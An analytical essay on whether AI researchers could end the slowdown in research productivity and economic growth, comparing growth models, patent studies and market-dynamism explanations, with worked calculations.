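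Supporters might reply that only human researchers have this trouble. Thorstad agrees that machines would cope better with the amount there is to know. But he argues that running out of easy discoveries is "a feature of problems, not agents", so it would slow machines too.

He is probably right about that, but growth depends on how much research gets done as well as on how hard it is. Thorstad says in a footnote that his claim is about what a fixed amount of research achieves, not how much research AI could supply. Chips are also an awkward example for him, because they improved far more than research on them got harder. If the amount of research done by AI had grown even roughly in step with the chips it ran on, it would have grown much faster than the difficulty. Thorstad's better point about chips is that physical limits are ending Moore's law.

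In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) contrast forecasts that AI will transform society with research productivity, which they note may be halving every 13 years or so, "not doubling as would be expected by the transformationalists". But forecasters such as Ray Kurzweil expect technology to keep doubling, not research productivity, and technology can keep doubling while research productivity falls, as happened with chips.

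Fisher and Severini describe three possible worlds, in which innovations arrive more slowly than new bottlenecks, at the same pace, or faster. They think we cannot tell from history which one we live in, and they don't predict stagnation themselves. They also criticise sceptics. The forecaster Theodore Modis, who believes that most growth follows an S-shaped curve, predicted in 2005 that internet use would level off at about 72%. It has since passed 90% in the United States.

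Magnus Vinding, a writer on ethics and the long-term future, points to the slowing growth of the world economy, from more than 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s. The economy has doubled roughly three times since 1960, and he says that earlier in history three doublings had always brought clearly faster growth. For example, the economy doubled about three times between 600 BC and 1715, and the Industrial Revolution followed. If growth peaked around 1960, people who expect the long acceleration to resume are extending a trend that has already ended.

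Vinding also points out that computers have been far better than people at some mental work, such as arithmetic, since about 1950. If human thinking were the main thing holding technology back, growth should have risen as machines took over more of it, but it fell. He concludes that progress depends on many tools and processes, some of which can't get much better. Electric motors and power lines, for instance, already waste only about a tenth of the energy they handle.

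Vinding calls each of these observations weak evidence on its own, which seems right. World population growth fell from about 2% a year to a little over 1% over the same period, which alone accounts for perhaps two fifths of the slowdown in total output. The timing also fits the end of Kremer's loop, in which more people produce more ideas and those ideas support more people. On that reading, growth peaked because family size changed, and physical limits had little to do with it. Many technologies are still far from their limits. A heat pump working across a difference of 10°C could in theory deliver 30 units of heat for each unit of electricity, but real ones deliver about four.

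### The premise about research effort

These writers don't all make the same argument, but the case against acceleration that draws on the slowdown goes roughly like this:

1. Each advance in technology makes the next one take more research effort.
2. Technology can therefore grow at a steady rate only if research effort keeps growing.
3. Research effort has grown because the population rose and a larger share of people became researchers, and neither can continue at the old pace for ever.
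4. **AI will not make research effort grow much faster than human researchers have.** (This is the premise that the other side denies.)
5. So technological progress will stay slow, or become slower still.

The evidence that research has become harder is fairly good, and many people who expect rapid growth accept it. Thorstad notes that Tom Davidson and David Roodman, who have both modelled explosive growth, build falling research productivity into their equations. But they reject the assumption that research effort will grow at roughly human rates. A country needs decades to raise and train more scientists, but if software could do research, the country could add copies as fast as it could build computers to run them.

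The sceptics have several answers. Gordon and Vinding argue that machines have been taking over mental work for decades and growth hasn't sped up. This is reasonable evidence against expecting much from partial automation. But machines did only some of the work, so the number of people available to do the rest still limited how much research got done. The record therefore can't show what would happen if machines did all of it.

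Thorstad and Vinding also expect physical obstacles to slow research. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and Thorstad doubts that anyone could make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight. If nine tenths of a process became instant and the rest took as long as before, the whole process would be only ten times faster. This is a serious objection to an explosion within months, but making research ten times faster would still transform growth.

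Fisher and Severini cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected that AI trained on human work would not outperform humans. That expectation now looks wrong. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) are sceptical of explosive economic growth but say that AI's capabilities are already exploding. They point to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.

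Moll and Imas still think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, because GDP responds slowly to new capabilities. But they suggest 4–5% as a reasonable baseline, about twice what Americans are used to and several times Gordon's forecast. So economists can now doubt explosive growth without expecting AI to progress slowly. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how fast AI will improve.

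## The view that AI researchers could end the slowdown

People who expect AI to bring fast growth often argue from history. For thousands of years, population and technology drove each other upwards, and proponents of this view think AI researchers could take the place of the extra people.

### The doomsday equation

In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a paper in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had fitted a curve to 24 estimates of the world's population since the time of Christ:

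population = 179 billion ÷ (years left until late 2026)^0.99

The curve typically came within about 7% of the estimates. Because the exponent is almost 1, population roughly doubles each time the remaining years halve, and it becomes infinite when none remain. The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, and the paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way (Gibbs, 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*).

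The day passed with a little over 8 billion people alive, whereas the formula gives about 27 billion even for 2020. But the formula had stayed fairly accurate for decades. It gives 5.0 billion for 1990, when the true figure was about 5.3 billion, and the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that its accuracy began to falter only around 1993. In 1960 the population was growing by about 2% a year, compared with 1.5% in the formula, so the formula took decades to overtake the real population even though the real growth rate soon stopped rising.

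Von Foerster explained this by people's ability to communicate, which lets a larger population cooperate more effectively against nature. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) proposed an economic mechanism instead. In its model, output depends on technology, labour and a fixed amount of land, and population grows until income per person falls to subsistence. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, regardless of the population's size.

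If land's share of income is a third, 1% better technology feeds 3% more people. Technology also improves in proportion to the number of possible inventors. Putting the two together gives

growth rate of population = constant × population

The table tests this with Kremer's figures. If the equation held exactly, the last column would be constant.

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth, % a year | Growth per billion people |
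|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19 | 0.7 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58 | 0.6 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.02 | 0.7 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.81 | 0.4 |

That is a decent fit for such a crude model, though the table leaves out the centuries of plague and war in which population stood still or fell. The fit is much worse before the year 1. In 5000 BC the figure in the last column would be about 7, based on population estimates that are largely guesswork.

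Kremer also compared five regions that had no contact with one another for thousands of years. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BC, which had a 1 in 120 chance of happening by luck. Still, good land and useful animals might have given a region both more people and better technology, without the first causing the second.

The feedback loop between technology and the number of researchers can speed growth up even if ideas get harder to find. If land's share is a third, population growth in Kremer's model still rises with population when β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, is 1, but only as population's two-thirds power. The acceleration disappears once β reaches 3, which is close to the 3.1 that Bloom and colleagues estimated for modern America. If land's share is only a tenth, however, β would have to reach 10. So a high β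 doesn't by itself rule out accelerating growth, because the outcome also depends on how strongly better technology increases the number of people doing research.

### Smaller families

Kremer's fuller model can explain why the acceleration ended. Population takes time to respond to better technology, so once technology improves fast enough, incomes rise above subsistence and families become smaller.

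Scott Alexander argued in a 2019 essay that AI might end the slowdown by doing research. He credits most of the essay's good ideas to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Alexander wrote that machines such as tractors let industry turn money into output without more people, but tractors can't invent things. AI might restore the feedback loop between economic growth and invention, because money could buy computers that do research. He didn't think these systems would need to be much smarter than people, as long as the computing power devoted to research grew along with the economy.

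The change in population explains why growth stopped accelerating better than it explains why growth slowed. American research effort kept growing by about 4% a year after families became smaller, because a rising share of people became researchers. The fall in growth therefore needs another explanation, such as research becoming harder. Alexander's essay mentions both the rising share of researchers and the increasing difficulty of research, but treats them as less important than the change in population.

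### Roodman's model of world output

Roodman (2020) applied the same thinking to world economic output in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). His figures start in 10,000 BC with output of $1.6 billion (4 million people living on $400 a year each) and end in 2019 with $74 trillion.

He uses a simple example to explain why growth accelerates. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double every input, and increasing returns raise output to 4. The next generation can therefore invest four times as much. Each input triples from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. Growth keeps getting faster because the economy invests its output in every input, including people and technology.

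The version Roodman fitted to history has only one variable, world output, plus random shocks. It puts the median date for infinite output at 2047, give or take 16 years. Roodman doesn't expect this to happen, but he takes the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could shoot up or crash. When he adds natural resources that growth uses up, the simulated economy explodes and then collapses.

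Roodman also tested the model by fitting it to the data up to a given date and comparing its projections with the next figure. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the projections, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also surprisingly high. All four figures since 1990 were surprisingly low.

Magnus Vinding, who argues that growth peaked around 1960, thinks this is a serious failure. The world economy doubled only about 15 times in the 12,000 years the record covers, and three of those doublings have come since 1960. So although the model misses only the last few decades, it fails for about a fifth of the record when measured in doublings, and the data for that fifth are the most reliable. The model's basic trend line also puts world output at $500 trillion in 2037, which would have required average growth of 11% a year from 2019.

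The objection seems right about the trend, since a curve fitted to ancient population estimates is not a good reason to expect explosive growth. Supporters have to rely on the mechanism instead and show that AI would restore it.

### Davidson's case for explosive growth

Davidson (2021) takes this approach in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, another report for Open Philanthropy. He defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year. He says that models like Roodman's shouldn't be trusted for the period since about 1880, because they assume that more output leads to more people, which was no longer true in developed countries. We would therefore expect the models to overestimate recent growth, and they do.

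Davidson then imagines Google announcing robots that could do any job a person can do, for less money. Society could use output to build more robots, so the labour force would again grow with the economy. He adds such robots to a wide range of standard growth models, and most of the models produce accelerating growth for plausible values of β.

Davidson came to doubt one possible objection, that the acceleration ended because research became much harder in the twentieth century. In the models he examined, growth would have kept accelerating if population had kept responding to output, even with research getting harder as fast as it did. Smaller families would have ended the acceleration even if research had been getting harder much more slowly. He admits that the question remains open, since both results come from models and cannot be tested by experiment.

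A more basic objection is that the loop may not explain the earlier history either. According to Davidson, most papers on very long-run growth describe a structural change in the economy around the Industrial Revolution. Growth might have sped up once, over a few centuries, without a steady acceleration before or after. Roodman's surprisingly high figures for the nineteenth century fit this view, while Kremer's evidence from isolated regions supports the loop. Davidson thinks the loop was probably important, but that the ancient data are too poor to be sure.

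Davidson gives a probability of more than 30% to sufficiently advanced AI arriving this century, and more than a third to explosive growth if it does, for a combined probability of a little over 10%. Without such AI, he expects growth to slow as population growth slows. Both forecasts come from the same kind of model, which implies slow growth while people still do the research, so slow growth up to now is not evidence against explosive growth later.

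Data on world output so far provide only a weak test of these forecasts. Roodman's model gives 2043 as the median date for the first year of 30% growth, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. Expectations about AI have changed more than the output evidence has. Davidson cited a survey in which AI specialists gave a 30% or 60% chance of full automation by 2080, depending on how the question was framed. Four years later, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, thought AI would probably match the combined research effort of all human researchers within two decades, and perhaps well within one.

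### Researchers who can be copied

The economist Benjamin Jones uses the phrase "burden of knowledge" for the growing amount that human researchers must learn before they reach the frontier of their field. In a 2009 paper on American patents, he found that inventors were getting their first patent at a later age, becoming more specialised, and becoming more likely to work in teams. If each generation spends longer learning what is already known, it has fewer years left to add to it.

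An AI developer also pays heavily to train a system, but only once, because every copy starts with everything the original learned. In Romer's terms, a scientist's training is rival because it is tied to one person. A trained model is closer to an idea, since any number of computers can run it at the same time.

Ekerdt and Wu found that the average ability of American researchers fell as the profession grew. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the ten-millionth copy of an AI system is as able as the first, so λ might be closer to 1 for machines than for people. But systems with the same training may have the same ideas, which would mean more duplication.

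None of this answers Thorstad's argument that machines would run out of easy discoveries too, so the optimists' case depends mostly on how many machines there will be. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the number of AI systems of a given ability that the world can run grows about 25-fold a year, because software efficiency grows roughly tenfold and computing power grows 2.5-fold.

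The more recent *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The paper adds that later systems may each need far more computing power. If so, the number of useful AI researchers would grow more slowly than these figures imply.

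### Three centuries of progress in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the idea production function to estimate how growth in AI research effort would affect technological progress. They start at the point where AI contributes as much research as all human researchers together. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort then grows fivefold a year for a decade, because efficiency improves 2.5-fold and the computing power for running AI doubles each year. They find that technology reaches about 50 times its starting level, which would take more than 300 years at the ordinary rate of progress.

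They set λ to 0.75 and β to 2.4, the values Bloom and colleagues use for the American economy when allowing for duplication. With research effort growing by 4% a year, technology then grows by 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4 = 1.25% a year. This rate, their "ordinary progress", is about twice as fast as recent American TFP growth.

If technology and research effort both start at 1, α is 0.0125. The equation implies that A^2.4 increases at a yearly rate of

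2.4 × 0.0125 × S^0.75 = 0.03 × S^0.75

Effort S after t years is 5^t, so S^0.75 is multiplied by 5^0.75, or about 3.34, every year. Adding up the increases from the start to year t gives

A^2.4 = 1 + 0.03 × (3.34^t − 1) ÷ 1.207

where 1.207 is the natural logarithm of 3.34. After ten years, 3.34^t is about 175,000 (using the unrounded value), so A^2.4 is about 4,343. Raising that to the power 1/2.4 gives the level of technology, which is about 33.

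| Years | Research effort | Effort after duplication | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 25 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 625 | 125 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 1,398 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 390,625 | 15,625 | 12 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 174,693 | 33 |

So under the stated assumptions, technology reaches 33 times its starting level, equal to about 280 years of progress at 1.25% a year. The published figure of 50 may come from calculating in whole-year steps. If effort rises fivefold before each year's research begins, technology reaches 49 times its starting level, equal to 310 years of progress. Starting with a total effort of 2, because AI has just doubled it, and multiplying that total by five each year gives 41 times.

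The discrepancy hardly affects their main claim that AI could bring a century of progress within a decade. In the exact calculation, a century's worth arrives after five and a half years. They also say that doubling research effort every year would be about enough for a century of progress in a decade. This is a slight overestimate, since doubling gives about 80 years of progress, and effort would have to grow about 2.2-fold a year to reach 100.

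The calculation doesn't include the loop that Alexander and Davidson describe. MacAskill and Moorhouse base the growth of research effort on trends in computing and assume it continues for ten years, regardless of what happens to output. By the end, technology is growing by about 65% a year, but progress would slow again if research effort then stopped growing. Genewein and colleagues also call it a strong assumption that growth can keep accelerating, because finite systems usually reach some limit and level off.

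### Whether machines can replace researchers

This argument depends almost entirely on the premise that an AI system's research can substitute for a human researcher's, however many AI systems there already are. By the end of the decade in the example, there is the equivalent of almost ten million AI researchers for every human researcher at the start. The equation counts them all as ordinary researchers who duplicate each other's work to the usual extent.

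MacAskill and Moorhouse say this is too simple. Scientists also do manual work, wait for experiments to finish, and use expensive equipment. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, no matter how many AI systems are available to analyze the results. As thinking becomes abundant, each extra unit should therefore add less.

They still think a century of progress in a decade is likely. One of their reasons is that the pace of technology is an average across fields. Even if medicine and particle physics didn't advance at all, mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance enough to make up for it. The recent AI achievements that Genewein and colleagues list are mostly in mathematics and software, where research needs few physical experiments. The argument from averages seems the weakest of their reasons, because better algorithms are a poor substitute for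 better medicine or cheaper houses.

Their point about experiments is better. If laboratory time were scarce and thought abundant, it would make sense to devote the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to choosing an experiment and analysing its results. Machines could also search existing scientific data and replace some experiments with simulations. Because each experiment would be so valuable, firms would have an incentive to build more laboratories, with people doing the work at first and robots later.

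MacAskill and Moorhouse add that human brains didn't evolve to do science, so machines built for it might do much better. Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years to match what AlphaFold did in one year, although its predictions don't replace everything an experiment can reveal.

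Davidson argues more broadly that whoever removed an obstacle of this kind would make a fortune, and that only one country would need to allow rapid growth for it to happen. China's economy grew by an average of 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018, though it was catching up with technology that already existed elsewhere. He puts the chance that some bottleneck would prevent 30% growth at less than half, but says he has spent very little time on the question.

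MacAskill and Moorhouse also try a more pessimistic equation, which they credit to the economist Phil Trammell. It makes the growth rate of technology depend on the logarithm of research effort, so every tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the growth rate. A small increase in effort has the same effect as before, but a very large one has a much smaller effect. If ideas don't get harder to find, multiplying effort by ten million raises the growth of technology from 1.5% to about 20% a year. If they do get harder to find, with β = 2.4, and effort again grows fivefold a year while technology starts out growing at 1.25% a year, technology rises by only 60% over the decade. That is about 38 years of ordinary progress, compared with 280 in the original calculation.

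## The view that the trouble lies in markets rather than research

Most of the sceptics and optimists described so far agree that research has become harder, but disagree about whether machines could supply enough of it. A third group thinks that researchers still produce useful ideas at the old rate, and that growth has slowed because of what happens to those ideas in firms and markets. If so, more researchers, human or artificial, might not be enough to end the slowdown.

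Karthik Tadepalli illustrates this in Asterisk with an example from farming. Suppose plant breeders keep producing better seeds, but farmers don't buy them because they haven't heard of them or don't want to risk a harvest on a new variety. Crop yields would stagnate. Bloom and colleagues infer ideas from yields, so they would record a fall in research productivity even though the breeders were doing as well as ever. Distinguishing a decline in research from a failure to adopt its results requires a measure of ideas that doesn't depend on growth.

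### Counting ideas separately from growth

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, use patents as that measure. They matched American patents to confidential Census Bureau records of nearly all private employers outside farming, from 1977 to 2021. Earlier studies mostly looked at publicly listed companies, whose share of patents fell from 63% to 55% over the period. Firms' research spending, adjusted for consumer prices, rose 2.9-fold.

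Patents per dollar of research rose overall to about 1.5 times their initial level but fell among listed companies, which may be why earlier researchers found a decline. Dividing spending by skilled wages, as Bloom and colleagues do, would make the overall rise larger, because those wages grew faster than prices.

Counting patents gives a trivial one as much weight as an important one, so Fort and colleagues also count citations by other firms and "breakthrough" patents. They take their definition of a breakthrough from *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2018), which compares the texts of patents. The text of a breakthrough patent, such as the telephone's or the typewriter's, differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Citations per research dollar rose and then levelled off. Breakthroughs per dollar surged with the personal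 computer and the internet and then dropped, but ended above their starting level.

Patents per dollar could rise on average even if an extra dollar produced fewer patents than it used to. Fort and colleagues therefore followed individual firms to see how many more patents each got when it did more research. In the late 1970s, a firm that doubled its research could expect about 20% more patents, and by 2012–16 it could expect about 40% more. (In their equation, patents depend on research raised to a power, which rose from 0.26 to 0.48.) Each extra dollar still adds fewer patents than the one before, but returns diminish more slowly than they did in the late 1970s.

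They also checked whether firms in general now get fewer patents from a given amount of research. They found a clear decline in only two of 18 versions of the test, but one of those is the most conventional, which compares all granted patents with research spending. In that version, patents grew noticeably more slowly than expected from firms' research spending.

### Patents and the growth of firms

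Fort and colleagues then compared the growth of each firm's patent stock with the growth of its sales per worker over five years, allowing for the firm's size and age. In 1977–82, sales per worker grew 1.2 percentage points more at firms whose patent stock grew 10 points faster. By 2012–17 the figure was 3.7 points. The link is weaker for total sales, with employment held constant, but it also doesn't decline over time.

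In the 2026 version of their paper, Fort and colleagues find that firms benefit from their own patents at least as much as before. The decline is in the part of growth that patenting firms have in common, however much each of them patents. Popular accounts tend to miss this. In Asterisk, Tadepalli concludes that inventions face higher barriers to commercial use and that the economic impact of ideas is fading. Tadepalli was working from a 2025 draft, whose evidence included a fall in the stock market's valuation of the average patent. The main text of the 2026 version leaves out that evidence.

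The table breaks down patenting firms' sales growth in each five-year period, in percentage points. "Other" is mostly this common growth, plus small effects of firms' size and age.

| Period | Total growth | From patents | From employment | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–82 | −5 | 1 | 9 | −15 |
| 1982–87 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 1987–92 | 27 | 2 | 6 | 19 |
| 1992–97 | 11 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 1997–2002 | 15 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
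| 2002–07 | 10 | 3 | −1 | 8 |
| 2007–12 | −6 | 2 | −5 | −3 |
| 2012–17 | 6 | 2 | 5 | −1 |

The last column turned negative after 2007. The 2007–12 figure includes the financial crisis, and the very high figure for 1987–92 is partly an artefact of the government's sales data, which first covered finance in 1992. But neither the crisis nor the change in coverage explains the low figure for 2012–17.

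In the patents column, firms' own patents account for 8 points of growth in the first 20 years and 11 points in the next 20. Research spending nearly tripled, so the increase should have been larger under Romer's model, in which growth rises in proportion to research.

### Why more research did not bring faster growth

The findings differ partly because Fort and colleagues count new patents per dollar, whereas Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth per researcher. Research can do well by the first measure and badly by the second.

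Suppose the stock of patents doubled while patents per unit of research rose 1.5-fold. In Romer's model, percentage growth per researcher stays constant, so patents per unit of research would have doubled too. With λ = 1, the idea production function makes patents per unit of research proportional to A^(1−β), where A is the stock of patents. The 1.5-fold rise therefore means 2^(1−β) = 1.5, which gives a β of about 0.4. Ideas would be getting harder to find by Bloom and colleagues' definition, but far more slowly than their β estimate of 3.1 for the whole economy implies.

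The blog post *Is the fact that ideas are nonrival the key to economic growth* (2020) notes that Bloom and colleagues considered "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" a more accurate title in some ways. Under that title, the two papers would seem much less opposed.

Fort and colleagues acknowledge that more research can bring more patents each year without making the stock of patents grow faster. They add that the stock's growth rate rose over the period, with large swings, which is hard to reconcile with a steady decline. They also suggest that important ideas come in bursts. Another suggestion is that many American firms now design products at home and make them abroad, so sales by their American establishments understate what the ideas earn.

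Another difficulty is that much of an idea's value goes to firms that didn't invent it. The table counts this value under "Other". Fort and colleagues say that weaker spillovers might explain some of the decline in common growth, and they suspect that large firms have become better at keeping rivals away from their ideas. But spillovers would also weaken if new ideas were narrower and helped fewer other firms, which would be a problem with research rather than markets.

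### Workers and productive firms

An economy can become more productive without any firm improving. Suppose one firm produces $100,000 per worker and another $200,000, and they employ the same number of people. Average output per worker is $150,000. If half the workers at the first firm move to the second, the average rises to $175,000.

In *Declining Dynamism, Allocative Efficiency, and the Productivity Slowdown* (2017), Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues estimate how much of American productivity growth comes from improvement inside surviving firms, from workers moving among those firms, and from firms opening and closing. Between 1997–99 and 2004–06, average improvement inside firms hardly changed. The contributions from workers' moves and from firms opening and closing both fell, and together these declines accounted for the slowdown.

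Asterisk takes this to mean that firms have kept their capacity to innovate while less productive firms have gained market share. Decker and colleagues' results don't support either claim very well. Workers' moves still raised productivity in 2004–06, but by less than before. The average for improvement inside firms gives a corner shop the same weight as a giant retailer. About 90% of firms have fewer than 20 workers, and those firms employ only about a tenth of the workforce. When Decker and colleagues weight firms by employment, they find that improvement inside firms slowed too. It also slowed among the fastest-improving firms of every size, most of all among the largest.

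Decker and colleagues caution that slower progress inside firms may also have contributed. The causes are hard to separate because workers have less reason to move to leading firms if those firms have fewer new ideas.

This comparison has the advantage of stopping before the 2008 financial crisis. Equitable Growth objects to a related paper by the same economists because the paper's data after 2000 include the crisis, which could account for some of the change.

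### Lagging firms

Akcigit and Ates (2020), in *What Happened to U.S. Business Dynamism?*, attribute most of the decline in dynamism to weaker firms' failure to catch up with the leaders. Their model has a leader and a follower in each industry. Both do research, and the follower also has some chance of learning what the leader knows. When the two are close, both invest heavily to get ahead. If learning from the leader becomes harder, the leader pulls away and charges higher prices. The follower then does less research because it has less chance of catching up, fewer new firms enter, and the leader has less need to invest.

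They fitted the model to the American economy of the early 1980s, then changed corporate taxes, research subsidies, the cost of starting a firm and the chance of catching up. Slower catch-up accounted for 51% of the fall in the rate at which new firms appear, 84% of the rise in prices relative to costs, and 96% of the rise in market concentration. Making ideas harder to find reproduced only some of the trends on its own.

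These percentages aren't shares of the productivity slowdown. Akcigit and Ates (2020), in *Slowing Business Dynamism and Productivity Growth in the United States*, find that slower catch-up could lower long-run growth but could also raise it, because firms have more reason to innovate if rivals can't copy them. In the model, growth first rises as closely matched firms try harder to get ahead, then falls as more industries come to have a dominant leader. They suggest this pattern could help explain the boom that began in the mid-1990s and the slowdown that followed.

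Patent sales fit their account. The 1% of firms with the largest patent collections bought 30% of the patents sold in the 1980s and 55% by 2010. Inventors who join large established firms earn much more than those who join young firms, but their innovation declines in quantity and quality by comparison. This evidence doesn't prove that the leaders caused the slowdown. *No, Market Leaders Are Not Driving Declines in Innovation and Economic Dynamism* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that a widening gap between leaders and laggards can be beneficial.

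### Regulation, demography and timing

Nathan Goldschlag, who also worked on the patent study with Fort, and Adam Ozimek discuss other causes in *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* (2026), published by the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation. They cite Karahan, Pugsley and Şahin's finding that slower labour force growth since the 1970s was an important reason for the decline in startups.

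The evidence on regulation is mixed. In earlier work, Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok found that federal regulation alone can't explain why the economy has become less dynamic. But other economists have found that market leaders are much more likely than other firms to have political connections, and much less likely to innovate. These leaders might use their connections to keep competitors out.

The evidence for all these explanations comes from after the first slowdown began, around 1973, when American productivity growth fell by more than half. Fort and colleagues' data begin in 1977, Akcigit and Ates study changes since the early 1980s, and Decker and colleagues examine a slowdown that came after the late 1990s. This evidence therefore mainly concerns the later slowdown, and the larger one before it still needs an explanation.

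Weak markets also can't explain why it took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971 to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip. Transistor counts depend on what engineers can make, however slowly other firms adopt the chips. The market view is more plausible for the whole economy, where slow adoption could explain part of the high β that Bloom and colleagues find.

### Mismeasured output

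Research and markets could both be working well if statisticians were missing much of the output. They find it hard to value a free map on a phone, for instance, or a medical treatment that costs the same as an old one but works better.

Measurement error can explain a slowdown only if it grows. If official figures missed half a percentage point of growth every year, both before and after the slowdown began, correcting them would raise growth in both periods and leave the slowdown the same size. Statisticians also missed many improvements in the past.

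Goldin and colleagues estimate that mismeasurement explains only about 13% of the American productivity slowdown. After ten years, the slowdown they measure leaves output per hour about 15% lower than it would otherwise have been, and mismeasurement accounts for roughly 2 percentage points of that gap.

Prices also complicate the patent study. Fort and colleagues adjust each firm's revenue for consumer prices in general, not for the prices of what the firm sells. If a computer maker halves its price and sells the same number of machines, its revenue halves although its output hasn't changed. A patented invention that makes products cheaper can therefore benefit customers greatly without raising the firm's measured growth.

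### Patents as a measure of ideas

Fort and colleagues accept that patents capture only some ideas. Firms keep other ideas secret, and those may matter more for growth and may have become harder to find. The kinds of firms that patent have also changed. Manufacturers received over 70% of patents in the 1970s but only 30% by the 2010s, and their share of breakthroughs fell to 12%. It is difficult to compare a chemical process with a piece of software, or to know whether the Patent Office applied the same standard to both.

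The measures of quality only partly solve this problem. Citations can increase just because there are more later patents. Fort and colleagues adjust each patent's score for the average in its year before choosing breakthroughs. This helps with changes in language over two centuries, but it also hides any decline in quality that affects all patents equally.

Firms can also use patents mainly to obstruct rivals. Argente, Baslandze and colleagues find evidence in *Patents to Products* that market leaders do this, and that a patent is especially valuable to a large firm because it protects sales of existing products. This is a problem for combining the patent study with Akcigit and Ates's account, as Asterisk does. If leaders increasingly collect patents to keep competitors out, a rise in patents per dollar is weaker evidence that ideas are as easy to find as ever.

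Fort and colleagues reply that if patents had become less valuable, the link between patents and firms' growth should have weakened, and it hasn't. This is a good answer to the worry that firms now patent trivial things. It is a weaker answer to the worry that firms use patents to block rivals, because a patent that keeps out competitors lets its owner charge more, and higher prices raise sales per worker even if nobody has become more productive.

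On balance, the study makes it harder to believe that research in American firms has become dozens of times less productive since the 1970s, but it doesn't show that the same amount of research still produces as much economic growth as it used to.

### More ideas from AI

Goldschlag and Ozimek apply these findings to the prospect of millions of AI systems that could work on research independently, which Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, calls a "country of geniuses." They argue that if a shortage of ideas didn't hold growth back, many more ideas might not bring a productivity boom. They think policymakers should pay more attention to entrepreneurship and to how workers, capital and ideas move between firms. But they don't claim that ideas from AI would fail to raise growth.

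Fort and colleagues' patent study gives some reason to expect that more patents would raise growth even in a weak economy. Its equation adds growth from patents to the growth that firms have in common, so a weak economy doesn't reduce the benefit of an extra patent. In 2012–17, patents contributed about 2 percentage points of growth over five years. If firms' patent stocks grew ten times as fast and the link between patents and growth stayed the same, patents would contribute about 20 points, or nearly 4 points a year.

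At the latest exponent of 0.48, ten times as many patents would require about 120 times as much research. AI research effort grows fivefold a year in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, so a 120-fold increase would take about three years.

This calculation extrapolates far beyond the data, and adoption might not keep up with the supply of new ideas. A hospital that can safely introduce only one new system a year gains little from having ten to choose from. Barriers to adoption would then reduce the value of each extra idea, and a study of firms doing ordinary amounts of research might not detect this effect.

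AI could also speed up adoption. Akcigit and Ates's model takes as given the chance that a lagging firm catches up, and AI might raise that chance by helping the firm learn the leaders' methods. Lagging and leading firms could use the same AI system at the same time. Fort and colleagues cite Anthropic's Claude models as an example of a technology that raises productivity in many firms and industries at once. But if leading firms had better data or exclusive access to the best systems, AI could widen the gap instead.

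Some barriers have little to do with knowledge. Frey argues that AI's potential will remain limited until regulations, professional norms, insurance and the courts adapt, which takes much longer than releasing a new model. An AI system could take only minutes to prepare a hospital's application to use a new treatment, but the regulator would still have to approve it.

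## What the standard model predicts with human and with automated researchers

Sceptics and optimists about AI often use the same model, the semi-endogenous growth model that Charles Jones proposed in 1995. In this model, ideas get harder to find as technology advances, so steady growth needs ever more research effort. If only people can do research, the model predicts that growth will fade as the number of researchers levels off. It predicts faster growth if a growing economy can buy machines that do research, and explosive growth with enough automation.

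Both forecasts depend heavily on β, which measures how steeply research gets harder. The usual estimate for the American economy, 3.1, may be too high if weak markets or less able researchers explain part of the slowdown. It is still the natural starting point because most of the debate uses it.

### Growth with human researchers

In the idea production function, the growth rate of technology is proportional to S^λ · A^(−β), where S is research effort and A is the level of technology. For growth to stay constant, S^λ must rise exactly as fast as A^β. If research effort grows by n a year, S^λ grows by λn, while A^β grows at β times the growth rate of technology. Setting the two equal gives

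steady growth rate of technology = λn/β

In the long run, growth depends on how fast research effort grows, not on how large it is. A world with ten times as many researchers would have better technology, but that technology would eventually improve no faster.

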